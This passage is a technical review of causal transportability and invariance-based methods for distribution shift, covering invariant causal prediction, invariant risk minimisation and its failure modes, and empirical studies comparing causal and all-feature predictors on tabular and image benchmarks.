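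The map itself often added little. In the three-variable simulation, it did worse than the unchanged source model when shifts were small. For the largest shifts, its best statistically significant improvement reduced the error from 68.8 to 66.4. It helped more in a version of the lung cancer simulation where the algorithm was given the direction of a small shift, reducing the error by 60%.

### Streams in Portland

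The ecological test concerns the effect of tree cover along urban streams in Portland, Oregon, on dissolved oxygen. The data and causal graph come from *Transporting Causal Effects in Ecology*, by Tabell, Moser and colleagues. The source has 247 observations from several watersheds, and the target, Fanno Creek, has 100. Under the model's assumptions, the watersheds share the same mechanisms and differ only in a summary of elevation, rainfall and temperature.

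Tabell and colleagues use a standard adjustment, regressing oxygen on tree cover, season and the environmental summary, then averaging the predictions over conditions at Fanno Creek. Felekis and colleagues fit an equivalent linear model, treat its estimates as the truth, and check whether their own intervals contain those estimates at tree cover of 45%, 50%, 55% and 60%.

The directional interval contained all four values once the radius reached 2.0. But when the researchers used Fanno Creek's observational data to choose the radius, they got 0.2, and the interval at that radius was 0.05 wide and missed all four. Larger radii made the map fit those data worse, even though the true shift of 1.165 required a radius larger than 0.2. The general interval contained the values even at 0.2, but it was 0.70 wide, about four times their average size.

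The user therefore has to know from some other source how different Fanno Creek is. Anyone with enough data to measure that difference could use Tabell and colleagues' adjustment to get a single number, so the intervals would mainly help where such data are missing. The test also can't show whether tree cover has the same effect at Fanno Creek, because nobody planted or removed trees there and the "true" values come from a model that assumes the effect is the same.

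### What the analyst has to know beforehand

All these methods require an analyst to choose the variables, draw the graph and decide where the populations differ. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that this takes more knowledge than drawing a causal graph for one population. They also leave aside measurement error, biased selection of patients and small samples. Their standard definition gives both populations the same graph, so the analyst has to treat a difference between graphs, such as the one created by pumping from the river, as a changed mechanism.

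Data can expose some mistakes in the diagram. In the original example, where only age differs, treated people of the same age should recover at the same rate in both sets of records. If they don't, the diagram is wrong. But agreement doesn't prove the diagram is right. In the language-test example, two diagrams with different effects both fitted the pass rate.

Two papers propose ways to rely less on experts for the graph. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* suggests using causal discovery algorithms to infer it from data, and *Transportability without Graphs* (2025) describes a way to search for variables to adjust for without knowing the graph. Both approaches still need measurements of the variables that matter. If age explains the difference between two populations but wasn't recorded in either, a better graph of the other variables won't supply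 the missing ages.

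## Predictors that stay the same across environments

Transportability theory requires an analyst to draw a graph and say which mechanisms differ between environments. With data from several environments, the analyst can instead search for an invariant predictor, whose relation to the target is the same in all of them, and hope that the relation also holds in a new one.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrate the idea with three variables:

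X₁ := noise with variance s

Y := X₁ + noise with variance s

X₂ := Y + noise with variance 1

s differs between environments. For example, X₁ could be runoff, Y streamflow, and X₂ the reading of an imperfect river gauge, each measured relative to its average. The covariance of X₂ and Y is 2s and the variance of X₂ is 2s + 1, so the slope of Y on X₂ is 2s/(2s + 1). The other slopes can be calculated the same way.

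| Inputs in the regression | Slope | At s = 1 | At s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ alone | 2s/(2s + 1) | 2/3 | 20/21 |
| Both: slope on X₁ | 1/(s + 1) | 1/2 | 1/11 |
| Both: slope on X₂ | s/(s + 1) | 1/2 | 10/11 |

Only the regression on X₁ alone gives the same slope in every environment, and that slope is also the causal effect of X₁ on Y. If s is large, ordinary training on pooled data would produce a model that relies mostly on the gauge.

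### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned invariance into a statistical test for causes. They assume that some set S* of inputs satisfies, in every environment e,

Yᵉ = μ + Xᵉγ + εᵉ

where γ is zero for all inputs outside S*. The noise εᵉ must be independent of the inputs in S* and have the same distribution in every environment. In a linear model without hidden confounders, the direct causes of Y form such a set if the environments differ only through interventions on variables other than Y.

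The method has three steps:

1. Regress Y on every subset of the inputs, including the empty set.
2. Reject a subset if its coefficients or the variance of its residuals (the prediction errors) differ between environments by more than chance would explain, at a significance level α such as 5%.
3. Report only the inputs that appear in every subset that survives.

To apply this to the river, the noise in Y must have a constant variance, say 1. Suppose the variance of X₁ is 1 in one valley and 10 in another. With unlimited data the results are:

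| Subset | Slopes in the two valleys | Residual variance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2 and 11 | Rejected |
| X₁ | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | Accepted |
| X₂ | 2/3 and 11/12 | 2/3 and 11/12 | Rejected |
| X₁ and X₂ | (½, ½) and (½, ½) | ½ and ½ | Accepted |

The last subset is accepted even though X₂ is an effect of Y, because p(y | x₁, x₂) does not depend on how much X₁ varies. The two accepted subsets share only X₁, so the method correctly identifies X₁ as a cause and leaves out X₂.

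It guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, every reported input belongs to S*. This holds because the test accepts S* with probability at least 1 − α, and whenever it does, the intersection contains only inputs in S*.

The method may still miss causes. If the valleys differed only in the gauge's noise, Y would have the same distribution in both, so the test would accept the empty set and the method would report no causes. Apart from test errors, this always happens when there is only one environment. Peters and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the method finds all the direct causes if, for example, each input has an environment with an intervention on that input alone. One additional environment can also be enough if it changes the noise of every input at once.

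Testing every subset also limits the number of inputs, since 20 inputs have more than a million subsets. The assumption about noise is restrictive too. In the original example, the noise in Y has variance s, which changes between environments, so the residual variance for X₁ also changes. The test would therefore reject all four subsets, including the correct one.

Peters and colleagues also describe a version that allows hidden confounders. It looks for coefficients γ that give Y − Xγ the same distribution in every environment, without requiring it to be independent of X. This would work for the earlier example in which doctors at site A gave higher doses to fitter patients and doctors at site B did the opposite. The variance of Y − γX, leaving out the noise, is

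site A: (2 − γ)² + 9 + 3(2 − γ)

site B: (2 − γ)² + 9 − 3(2 − γ)

These are equal only at γ = 2, the drug's true effect. The calculation assumes that the drug's effect, the distribution of fitness, and the effect of fitness on recovery are the same at both sites. We cannot confirm these assumptions from the records.

### The worst-case theorem

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, prove that an invariant predictor is the safest choice when other relations can change without limit. Their theorem concerns the coefficients b that achieve

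min over b of max over P of E[(Y − Xb)²]

where P ranges over all distributions with the same p(y | x) for the inputs in S*. Regressing Y on those inputs and ignoring the rest achieves this minimum. If S* consists of the direct causes, the result is the causal coefficients. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) similarly describes the causal parameter as the solution to a worst-case prediction problem. The intuition is that the permitted environments include some where every other input is irrelevant noise, and no predictor can beat the causal one there.

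The theorem assumes that Y is a linear function of the inputs in S* plus independent noise, and that this relation is the same in all the training environments and in the new one. Training data can test this assumption only for the training environments. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues believe that nothing useful can be proved about an unseen environment without an assumption like this.

The causal predictor can do much worse than other predictors when shifts are mild. The next table compares X₁ with the best predictor for s = 10, which is (X₁ + 10X₂)/11.

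| New environment | Mean squared error of X₁ | Mean squared error of (X₁ + 10X₂)/11 |
|---|---|---|
| No change (s = 10) | 10 | 0.9 |
| s falls to 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| s = 10, gauge noise rises from 1 to 20 | 10 | 16.6 |
| s = 10, gauge stuck at 0 | 10 | 18.3 |
| s = 10, gauge stuck at 100 | 10 | 8,283 |

Even when s falls from 10 to 1, using the gauge is still better than ignoring it, although the weights are no longer ideal. This changes only when the gauge itself gets much worse.

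If a modeller knows that the variance of the gauge's noise will never exceed V, the safest predictor is

X₁ + c(X₂ − X₁), with c = s/(s + V)

For s = 10, the weight c on the gauge is 0.91 if V = 1 and 0.1 if V = 90. The weight reaches zero only if V has no limit. *Optimal worst-risk minimization in structural equation models with random coefficients* (2023) studies bounded shifts of this general kind. Anchor regression, an older method for linear models, also offers a compromise between using all the inputs and using only the causes.

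Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also compare the invariant predictor with one trained on pooled data, in a model where the effect of Y on a non-causal input varies at random between environments. If that effect averages zero, the invariant predictor has a lower average error. If the average is not zero, the invariant predictor has a lower average error only when the effect varies enough between environments.

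### Invariant risk minimisation

Testing subsets makes little sense for an image, where no individual pixel is a cause of the label. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose learning a representation Φ, a function that turns the raw inputs into features, together with a final predictor w that uses those features. If Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) solves

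minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ)

subject to: w minimises Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) in every training environment

The constraint requires that refitting w in any one environment would not improve predictions there. For squared error, this means the average of Y for each value of Φ must be the same in all environments. The noise around that average can differ, so IRM can handle the original river example.

Solving this exactly is difficult, because checking the constraint requires a separate optimisation for each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes w at the number 1 and adds a penalty:

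Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ (d/dw Rᵉ(wΦ) at w = 1)²]

Here Φ produces the prediction itself. The derivative is zero if multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would not reduce the error. The penalty has weight λ, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

For squared error, the derivative is zero when E[Φ(Φ − Y)] = 0. In the river example, a linear predictor aX₁ + bX₂ meets this condition if

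b² + s[(a + b)² + b² − a − 2b] = 0

This can hold at two different values of s only if b is 0 and a is 0 or 1. Two environments therefore leave only two predictors, X₁ and the useless prediction of zero, and X₁ has the lower loss.

Risk extrapolation instead penalises differences in the loss itself. The main version in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) minimises

Σₑ Rᵉ + β Var(R¹, …, Rᵐ)

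where β is the weight of the penalty and m the number of environments. In a linear model, equal losses guarantee the causal coefficients if the environments include three different interventions on each input. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) requires interventions only on inputs that are effects of Y, with weaker conditions on the others. Penalising unequal losses works badly if some environments are noisier than others. In the river example, the error of the causal predictor is s, so the penalty counts against the correct answer.

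### How invariant risk minimisation can fail

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies how many environments IRM needs. In its model, each example has a label of +1 or −1, invariant features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, and dₑ environmental features whose relation to the label varies. The raw data are a function of all these features. If that function is linear, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when there are more than dₑ environments. With dₑ environments or fewer, the solution generally relies on environmental features.

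For example, suppose two environmental features average (3, 1) for positive cases at one hospital and (1, 3) at another, with the signs reversed for negative cases and the same noise throughout. Neither feature has a stable relation to the label, but their sum averages 4 for positive cases at both hospitals, so IRM would treat the sum as invariant. At a third hospital where positive cases average (−3, −1), the sum would point to the wrong label. Including that hospital in training would expose the problem, but hundreds of such features would require hundreds of hospitals.

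The original IRM paper gave a less favourable count of the environments needed. As Rosenfeld and colleagues summarise it, a representation of rank r built from d raw inputs needs roughly d − r + d/r environments, or about 100 environments for 100 inputs and a rank of 10.

For nonlinear functions, even many training environments may not be enough to rule out predictors that rely on environmental features. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features when an input is close to the training data, and all the features otherwise. With many environmental features, it matches the best invariant predictor on almost all the training data and incurs almost no IRMv1 penalty. In a sufficiently different environment, it behaves like a predictor from ordinary training, and it is wrong on nearly every case if the environmental correlations reverse. This proves that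 the IRMv1 objective cannot reliably exclude such predictors, but not that a neural network trained in the usual way would find one.

In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found that invariant risk minimization (IRM) can fail with only two inputs. X₁, X₂ and Y each equal +1 or −1. X₁ matches Y in 90% of cases in every environment, while X₂ matches Y in 80% of cases in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% in a new one. The table shows half the mean squared error with unlimited data. "Practical IRM" means the limit of IRMv1 as λ grows.

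| Method | Training, 80% match | Training, 75% match | New, 10% match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical IRM | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predicting 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Exact IRM uses only X₁, as intended, but practical IRM relies on X₂ even more than ordinary training does. Its penalty checks only whether rescaling all the predictions would lower the error, a weaker condition than the one in the definition. Some predictors that use X₂ meet this weaker condition, and one of them has a lower training error than the invariant predictor. Adding more environments in which X₂ matches Y more than 72% of the time does not change the result.

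Whether practical IRM fails depends on how often X₁ and X₂ match Y. It finds the invariant predictor if X₁ matches Y in 75% of cases and X₂ matches Y in 90% of cases in one environment and 80% in the other. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on images with the same structure as the failing example, IRMv1 did about as badly as ordinary training.

Exact IRM also has two problems. First, several predictors can be invariant, and the one with the lowest training error may not have the lowest worst-case error. Second, samples are never perfectly representative. In an example with three environments, after the match rates were changed by at most half a percentage point, only a predictor that always outputs zero satisfied the strict practical condition. A moderate λ allows for such errors, but there is no established way to choose it.

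Invariance may also be the wrong goal if a hidden confounder's distribution differs between environments, as Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Shift Happens*. In their simulation, pooling the data reverses the relation between X and Y, as it did for the three typists, and IRM and risk extrapolation give a similarly wrong result. Adding summary statistics for each environment, such as the average of X, recovers the correct direction of the relation.

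The typists' errors, for example, fit

errors = 0.2 × speed − 0.5 × average speed + 30

Including average speed gives the correct effect of speeding up because average speed stands in for unmeasured skill, even though it does not cause errors here. The formula would work for a fourth typist only if that person's skill and average speed were related in the same way.

### Whether robust agents must learn causal models

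The worst-case theorem shows that causal knowledge is enough for a certain kind of robustness. Richens and Everitt (2024) argue in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that it is also necessary. An agent here is anything that makes decisions to maximise a score, including a classifier. Its regret is the gap between its average score and the best possible one.

"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" proves that if an agent decides optimally under a large set of shifts, its decisions alone are enough to work out the causal graph and all its probabilities. The graph includes every variable that influences the score, even those the agent cannot observe. If the agent has a small regret instead, its decisions give an approximate model. The model's errors grow in proportion to the regret, and it may lack some weak causal arrows.

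The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent forecasts whether a river will flood and scores one point if it is right. We tell it that a sluice upstream will be open with probability q, and that otherwise a barrier will make flooding impossible. If p is the probability of a flood with the sluice open, the overall probability is qp, so an optimal agent forecasts a flood once qp exceeds ½. If it switches at q = 0.625, then p = 0.8. If we repeat this with the sluice closed, the agent might switch at q = 0.833, which makes the probability of a flood with the sluice closed 0.6. The agent's forecasts then imply that opening the sluice raises the risk of flooding by 20 percentage points.

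The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its score. A flood forecast qualifies, but opening the sluice does not.
- The best decision depends on the distribution of those variables.
- The agent has low regret under all local interventions, which change a variable without reference to the others, and under all random mixtures of them.
- The environment is not one of the rare, finely tuned cases in which a variable's influence on the average score cancels out.

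The agent knows which shift has occurred but cannot retrain. Adapting without this knowledge is harder, so the result also applies to agents that can adapt to unknown shifts.

Richens and Everitt conclude that some transfer problems contain a hidden causal discovery problem. A classifier that can adapt to interventions on both its inputs and its labels must have information about whether the inputs cause the labels or the labels cause the inputs, and the joint distribution of the two generally doesn't provide it. Richens and Everitt present this as theoretical support for causal representation learning.

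That support is limited because the theorem assumes an agent that can cope with every possible intervention on every variable. No hospital model has to do this, and a model that copes with only a few interventions may need much less causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt expect such a model to have learned part of the causal model. The theorem also shows only that the agent's decisions contain the same information as a causal model. It does not imply that the agent stores a graph, or that training on data from several environments would produce an agent this robust. If the data cannot identify the causal model, no training method can achieve the required robustness.

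The condition that decisions must not affect the environment excludes most treatment decisions, but Richens and Everitt expected that it could be relaxed. *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, a later paper cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), addresses decisions that do affect the environment. Richens, Everitt and two co-authors later published *General agents contain world models* (2025), on agents that can pursue many goals.

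## Whether causal predictors transfer better in practice

According to the worst-case theorem, predictors built on direct causes have the lowest worst-case error when all other relations can change without limit. Real differences between hospitals or regions may be much milder. On real data so far, predictors restricted to causes have mostly done worse than predictors that use all available variables.

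In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released DomainBed, a collection of image datasets. Each dataset covers several environments, which this literature usually calls domains. In one dataset, models learn to recognise seven kinds of object from photographs, paintings and cartoons, and researchers commonly test them on sketches. In another, models learn to recognise wildlife from camera traps at three locations, and the test pictures come from a fourth. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ordinary training with methods designed for such changes, including invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and risk extrapolation, and found that none of these methods did systematically better.

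DomainBed compared training methods, but it could not compare causal inputs with other inputs, because an image has no separate column for each cause. Nastl and Hardt made that comparison in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), using tables of data, mostly about people, where they could choose the inputs by hand.

### Sixteen tasks

Nastl and Hardt used 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen came from TableShift, an existing benchmark for distribution shift. They sorted the features (the input columns) of each task with the help of published research and a medical practitioner:

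- A *causal* feature almost certainly influences the target, and it is hard to argue that the target influences the feature.
- *Arguably causal* features include all the causal ones, plus any that plausibly influence the target, even if the target may also influence them.
- An *anti-causal* feature is almost certainly an effect of the target.

For diabetes, the causal features are sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Diet and obesity are only arguably causal, because a diagnosis can change how people eat and insulin can make them gain weight. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal. The table shows the size of each feature set in five of the other tasks.

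| Target | Domain used for testing | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | People without a high school diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Voting for president | The US South | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| High blood pressure | Overweight and obese people | 18 | 14 | 5 |
| Death in hospital | Patients insured by Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

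Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison. They tried ensembles of decision trees, neural networks, methods for robustness to distribution shift, and five causal methods, including IRM and risk extrapolation. They tuned each method only on data from the training domains, then tested it on the new domain.

In all 16 tasks, allowing for statistical error, models using all the features were the most accurate in both the training domains and the new one. Models using arguably causal features came second, and models using only causal features came last. On moving to the new domain, the causal models lost significantly more accuracy than the models using all the features in seven tasks, and in seven tasks they did little more than predict the more common answer for everyone. Their accuracy fell less only in predicting hospital deaths, because the model always gave the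 same answer.

Five tasks had anti-causal features, which are effects of the target. In all five, adding these to the causal features also improved accuracy in the new domain. On their own, the anti-causal features predicted no better than a constant answer in the training domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain.

### The accuracies

Nastl and Hardt show their accuracies in graphs, but Reddy and colleagues published numbers for some of the same tasks. The table below gives their percentages of correct predictions with all the features, first in the training domains and then in the new one. Group DRO minimises the error in the worst training group.

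| Task | Ordinary neural network | Group DRO | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 82.9 → 81.5 | 82.7 → 80.2 | 67.9 → 60.2 |
| Food stamps | 84.7 → 82.0 | 84.5 → 81.4 | 80.9 → 78.0 |
| Hospital readmission | 65.8 → 61.8 | 60.5 → 57.6 | 50.3 → 50.9 |

IRM's accuracy in predicting income and food stamps was the same across five random starts. The model probably predicted the same outcome for everyone, since ignoring the inputs is one way to keep IRM's penalty low.

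Reddy and colleagues also compared the three feature sets, averaging over eight tasks and five random choices of settings. These are the accuracies in the new domain:

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| Risk extrapolation | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

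Every method does worst with the short list of causal features, but three of the five do slightly better with arguably causal features than with all features. Nastl and Hardt rank those two sets by their best tuned models, and the difference is usually small. In 15 of their 16 tasks, the drop in accuracy in the new domain was also indistinguishable between the two sets.

The short list is a poor substitute for the predictor in the theorem, which must include all the direct causes of the target. For predicting deaths in intensive care, the short list has only age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight, and nothing about how ill the patient is. If patients in the new domain are sicker, the relation between those five features and death will change even if every mechanism stays the same. Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that their strict rule may exclude direct causes, so they introduced the longer list.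 The longer list is the fairer test of the theory, and it performs roughly as well as using all the features.

### Causal methods and robustness checks

Eight of the tasks had enough training domains for the causal methods. None of these methods improved on standard models trained with arguably causal features.

Invariant causal prediction, which looks for subsets of features with a stable relation to the target, was usable in six tasks. It rejected every subset in four of them, found no causes in a fifth, and selected two features in the sixth, which was predicting unemployment. One of the two was whether the person had recently worked, which Nastl and Hardt consider a result of unemployment. The rejections mean that no subset of the recorded features had an exactly stable relation to the target. But some of these samples had more than 100,000 people, and with that many the test can reject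 a relation because of a difference too small to matter for prediction.

Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models to check whether their results depended on how they had classified the features. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets in each of 14 tasks. A subset clearly beat the full set in only one task, which was to predict whether a pupil would answer a question correctly in an online learning tool. In that task, accuracy at new schools rose when the model had no information about which skill the question tested.

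The skill influences whether a pupil gets the answer right, so removing a cause improved transfer here. Nastl and Hardt call this odd and do not explain it, but they report that the mix of skills differs greatly between the training and test schools. A model cannot learn how hard a skill is if its training schools rarely taught it. This would be a case of test inputs falling outside the training range, which can happen even when the mechanism is stable.

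They suggest a simple reason for the main result. Call people with the same combination of feature values a "kind", and suppose the new domain contains the same kinds of people as the old ones, in different proportions. If each kind has the same chance of a positive outcome as before, the best prediction for that kind also stays the same, whether or not the features are causes. A flexible model with plenty of data will come close to that prediction.

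Their simulations gave similar results. The researchers generated data with causes, effects, merely correlated features and hidden confounders, then shifted one part of the system at a time. Using all the features gave the best accuracy in nearly every case. Using only the causal features was better just when a large shift affected the anti-causal features alone.

### Unstable causes and stable correlations

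Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, object that many of the "causal" features do not behave as causes should. They examined Nastl and Hardt's own measurements of concept shift in the three tasks where using all features had the largest advantage over using only causal ones (income, voting, and public health insurance). In the income task, birthplace and race show large shifts, although Nastl and Hardt class both as causes. Many non-causal features hardly shift. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the causal labels are wrong or that there are hidden confounders.

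A third possibility is that the shifts appear because the measurements take one feature at a time, whereas stability is guaranteed in theory only when a model includes all the direct causes together. In the earlier example of two hospitals with opposite prescribing habits, treatment on its own shows a large concept shift, even though it is a cause and has the same effect in both places. The shift disappears once the model includes severity. Similarly, a shift in the relation between income and birthplace does not prove that anyone mislabelled birthplace.

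Their other observation is sound and probably more important: a correlation does not have to be causal to be stable. They demonstrate what follows with a simulation of the form

y = ax + s·r + noise

where x is the causal feature and r stands for the non-causal ones. (Machlanski and colleagues use several such features with fixed weights.) In training, s = 1. At s = 1 in the new domain, the model with all the features predicts better, and at s = −1 the causal model does.

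We can calculate how large a shift reverses the ranking. Suppose r and the noise each have variance 1, and r is unrelated to x. In the new domain, a model that uses only x has a mean squared error of 1 + s², while a model that learned to use r at full strength has an error of 1 + (1 − s)².

| s in the new domain | Error using x only | Error using x and r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 2 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1.56 | 1.06 |
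| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 (relation disappears) | 1 | 2 |
| −1 (relation reverses) | 2 | 5 |

Leaving r out is worthwhile only if its relation to y loses more than half its strength. If this account is right, the relations that matter in Nastl and Hardt's tables seldom weaken that much between American regions or social groups. The simulation would produce the same errors if r were a cause of y whose effect had reversed, so what matters is whether a relation is stable, and its causal status is only a guide to that.

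Machlanski and colleagues also criticise Nastl and Hardt for not checking whether features were stable before choosing them. This check would help when there are several training domains, but it cannot cover the new domain, because a modeller who needs a transferable model does not yet have outcomes from that domain.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Nastl and Hardt say their results do not contradict the theory but cast doubt on whether its assumptions hold in data of this kind. Machlanski and colleagues agree that the assumptions fail there but deny that this counts against causal modelling more broadly. Both positions imply that someone choosing model inputs from tables like these should use all the features.

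### Hidden confounding as an explanation

Reddy and colleagues explain the result by arguing that invariance may be the wrong goal when a hidden confounder's distribution differs between domains. A state's economy, for instance, can influence both household income and food stamp use. If nobody records economic conditions, a feature that carries information about them can improve predictions, even if the feature itself has no causal effect.

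They support this with information theory. I(A; B) is the amount of information that A gives about B. It is zero if the two are unrelated, and it cannot exceed one bit if either is a yes-or-no variable. Let E be the environment, Z the features that a model has learned, and Ŷ its prediction of the target Y. Then

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(Z; Y | E) + I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | Z) − I(Z; Y | Ŷ)

The terms on the right are:

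- how much the features reveal about the target within each environment
- label shift, or how much the frequency of the target differs between environments
- concept shift, or how much the environment still reveals about the target once the features are known
- information in the features that the prediction fails to use

This equation is correct. Reddy and colleagues then argue that if either all the features cause the target or the target causes all of them, hidden confounding makes label shift and concept shift cancel out, which would leave only the within-environment information and the unused information. A good model should therefore learn the relations specific to each environment, and searching only for invariance would not be enough.

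The proof of that step does not work. For features that cause the target, it relies on two inequalities:

I(Z; E | Y) ≥ I(Z; E)

I(Y; E) ≥ I(Y; E | Z)

But for any three variables,

I(Z; E | Y) − I(Z; E) = I(Y; E | Z) − I(Y; E)

The first inequality implies that this difference is at least zero, and the second implies that it is at most zero. Both can hold only if they are equalities, so the proof assumes the cancellation it sets out to establish. The version of *When Shifts Happen* that Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026 states the same two inequalities.

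The label shift and concept shift terms need not cancel in general. Suppose half the patients recover at each of two hospitals, but a hidden trait makes higher doses help at one and harm at the other. Label shift is zero because the recovery rates are equal, but concept shift is large. The two would still not cancel if the trait slightly influenced the dose.

Reddy and colleagues estimate concept shift in eight of the tasks, and seven of their estimates are between 1.88 and 2.13. The true values cannot be above 1 because the targets are yes-or-no variables. The estimates therefore cannot establish how much concept shift these datasets contain, or that hidden confounding caused it.

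The practical suggestion does not depend on the theorem. In one simulation, a hidden variable U influences everything else:

X := 0.3U + noise

Y := X − 2U + noise

Each of up to 20 further features equals 0.1U plus its own noise. None of them affects Y, but adding more steadily reduced the error in new environments, where U had a different average, because together they help estimate U. If the noise in each has variance 1, ten times the average of n such features equals U plus noise of variance 100/n, so one feature gives almost no information about U, while 20 give a usable estimate.

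Nastl and Hardt's data contain some likely examples. They removed non-causal features one at a time, and accuracy in the new domain fell when they removed state of residence from the predictors of high blood pressure, the hospital from those of sepsis, and marital status or insurance through an employer from those of income. They suggest that these features reflect economic and social conditions, or the kind of patient a hospital serves. That fits the hidden confounding explanation, although the features would also help if they reflected unmeasured causes of the target that influence none of the other inputs. Either way, they help only while they continue to reflect the same thing, so state of residence will not help in a state that was missing from the training data.

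### Benchmarks that do not punish shortcuts

Another line of criticism is that the usual benchmarks are too gentle. A spurious correlation, in this literature, is one that improves predictions in the training domains and harms them elsewhere. If such correlations were a serious problem in a benchmark, then models that exploited them more would do better in training domains and worse in new ones. In 2021, Miller and co-authors reported the opposite pattern, now called accuracy on the line. They compared many models on the same shift and found that those with higher accuracy in the training domain also had higher accuracy in the new one. The relation is close to a straight line after a probit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%:

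probit(accuracy in training domain) ≈ a × probit(accuracy in new domain)

The simulation with x and r shows when to expect each pattern. A model that gives r a weight of w has an error of 1 + (1 − w)² in training and 1 + (s − w)² in the new domain. If s is close to 1, both errors fall over almost the whole range as w rises from 0 to 1, so models that do better in training generally also do better in the new domain (accuracy on the line). If s is zero or negative, every increase in w over that range reduces the training error and raises the error in the new domain.

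Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes a similar condition in which non-causal correlations reverse or become much weaker in the new domain. The 2025 paper found accuracy on the line in most of the leading datasets. Its audit covered datasets from DomainBed and a similar collection called WILDS, as well as a set of online comments, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*. A win for ordinary training on datasets with accuracy on the line is little evidence of how well it would perform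 if a correlation reversed.

Ordinary training does lose on some datasets built around a changing correlation, by very different amounts. In ColoredMNIST, the images are handwritten digits, and their colour predicts the label less reliably in the test than in training. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports these accuracies in the new domain:

| Training images | Ordinary training | IRM | Training on grey images |
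|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 69% | 72% | 82% |
| 2,000 | 90% | 91% | 93% |

IRM helps, but its advantage shrinks from three points to one as the sample grows. The losses are much larger on two other datasets. In Waterbirds, a photograph's background is a misleading clue to the type of bird, and in CelebA, a person's gender is a misleading clue to hair colour. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that its method improved on ordinary training by 38.9% for Waterbirds and 49.5% for CelebA. The method also used a few unlabelled images from the new domain, which the causal methods above do not use. Most of the other methods in the comparison transferred poorly, and some did worse than ordinary training.

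This criticism explains why causal methods have had little chance to show an advantage, but not how often they would have one. If researchers keep only the datasets on which shortcuts fail, methods that avoid shortcuts will necessarily look good. Whether a hospital should use such a method depends on how often correlations reverse between real hospitals, and the datasets with accuracy on the line are also evidence about that. Nastl and Hardt put the burden on supporters of causal methods to find real datasets where the methods succeed. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

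Nastl and Hardt mention one promising case from intensive care. Nestor and co-authors trained models on hospital records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. In 2008 the hospital changed its information system, and models trained on the raw records became much less accurate. Other models used clinical concepts as inputs, with experts grouping measurements of the same bodily quantity, and these stayed surprisingly accurate. The hospital had changed how it recorded things, so the grouping worked as a translation between codes. This is better evidence for describing patients in the right variables than for discarding the non-causal ones.

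### Failures hidden by averages

Even on a benchmark with accuracy on the line, where models that are more accurate in the training domains also tend to be more accurate in new ones, there can be people for whom those models are less accurate. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes* (2022) reported inverse relations between the two accuracies on a set of tumour images from several hospitals and on four of five other datasets. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such relations systematically. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset and recorded which test examples each model got right. Their algorithm, OODSelect, then looks for the subset of a given size on which accuracy correlates most negatively with accuracy in the training domains. They measured the final correlation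 on models that had not been used to select the subset.

| Test data | Examples | Largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or below |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
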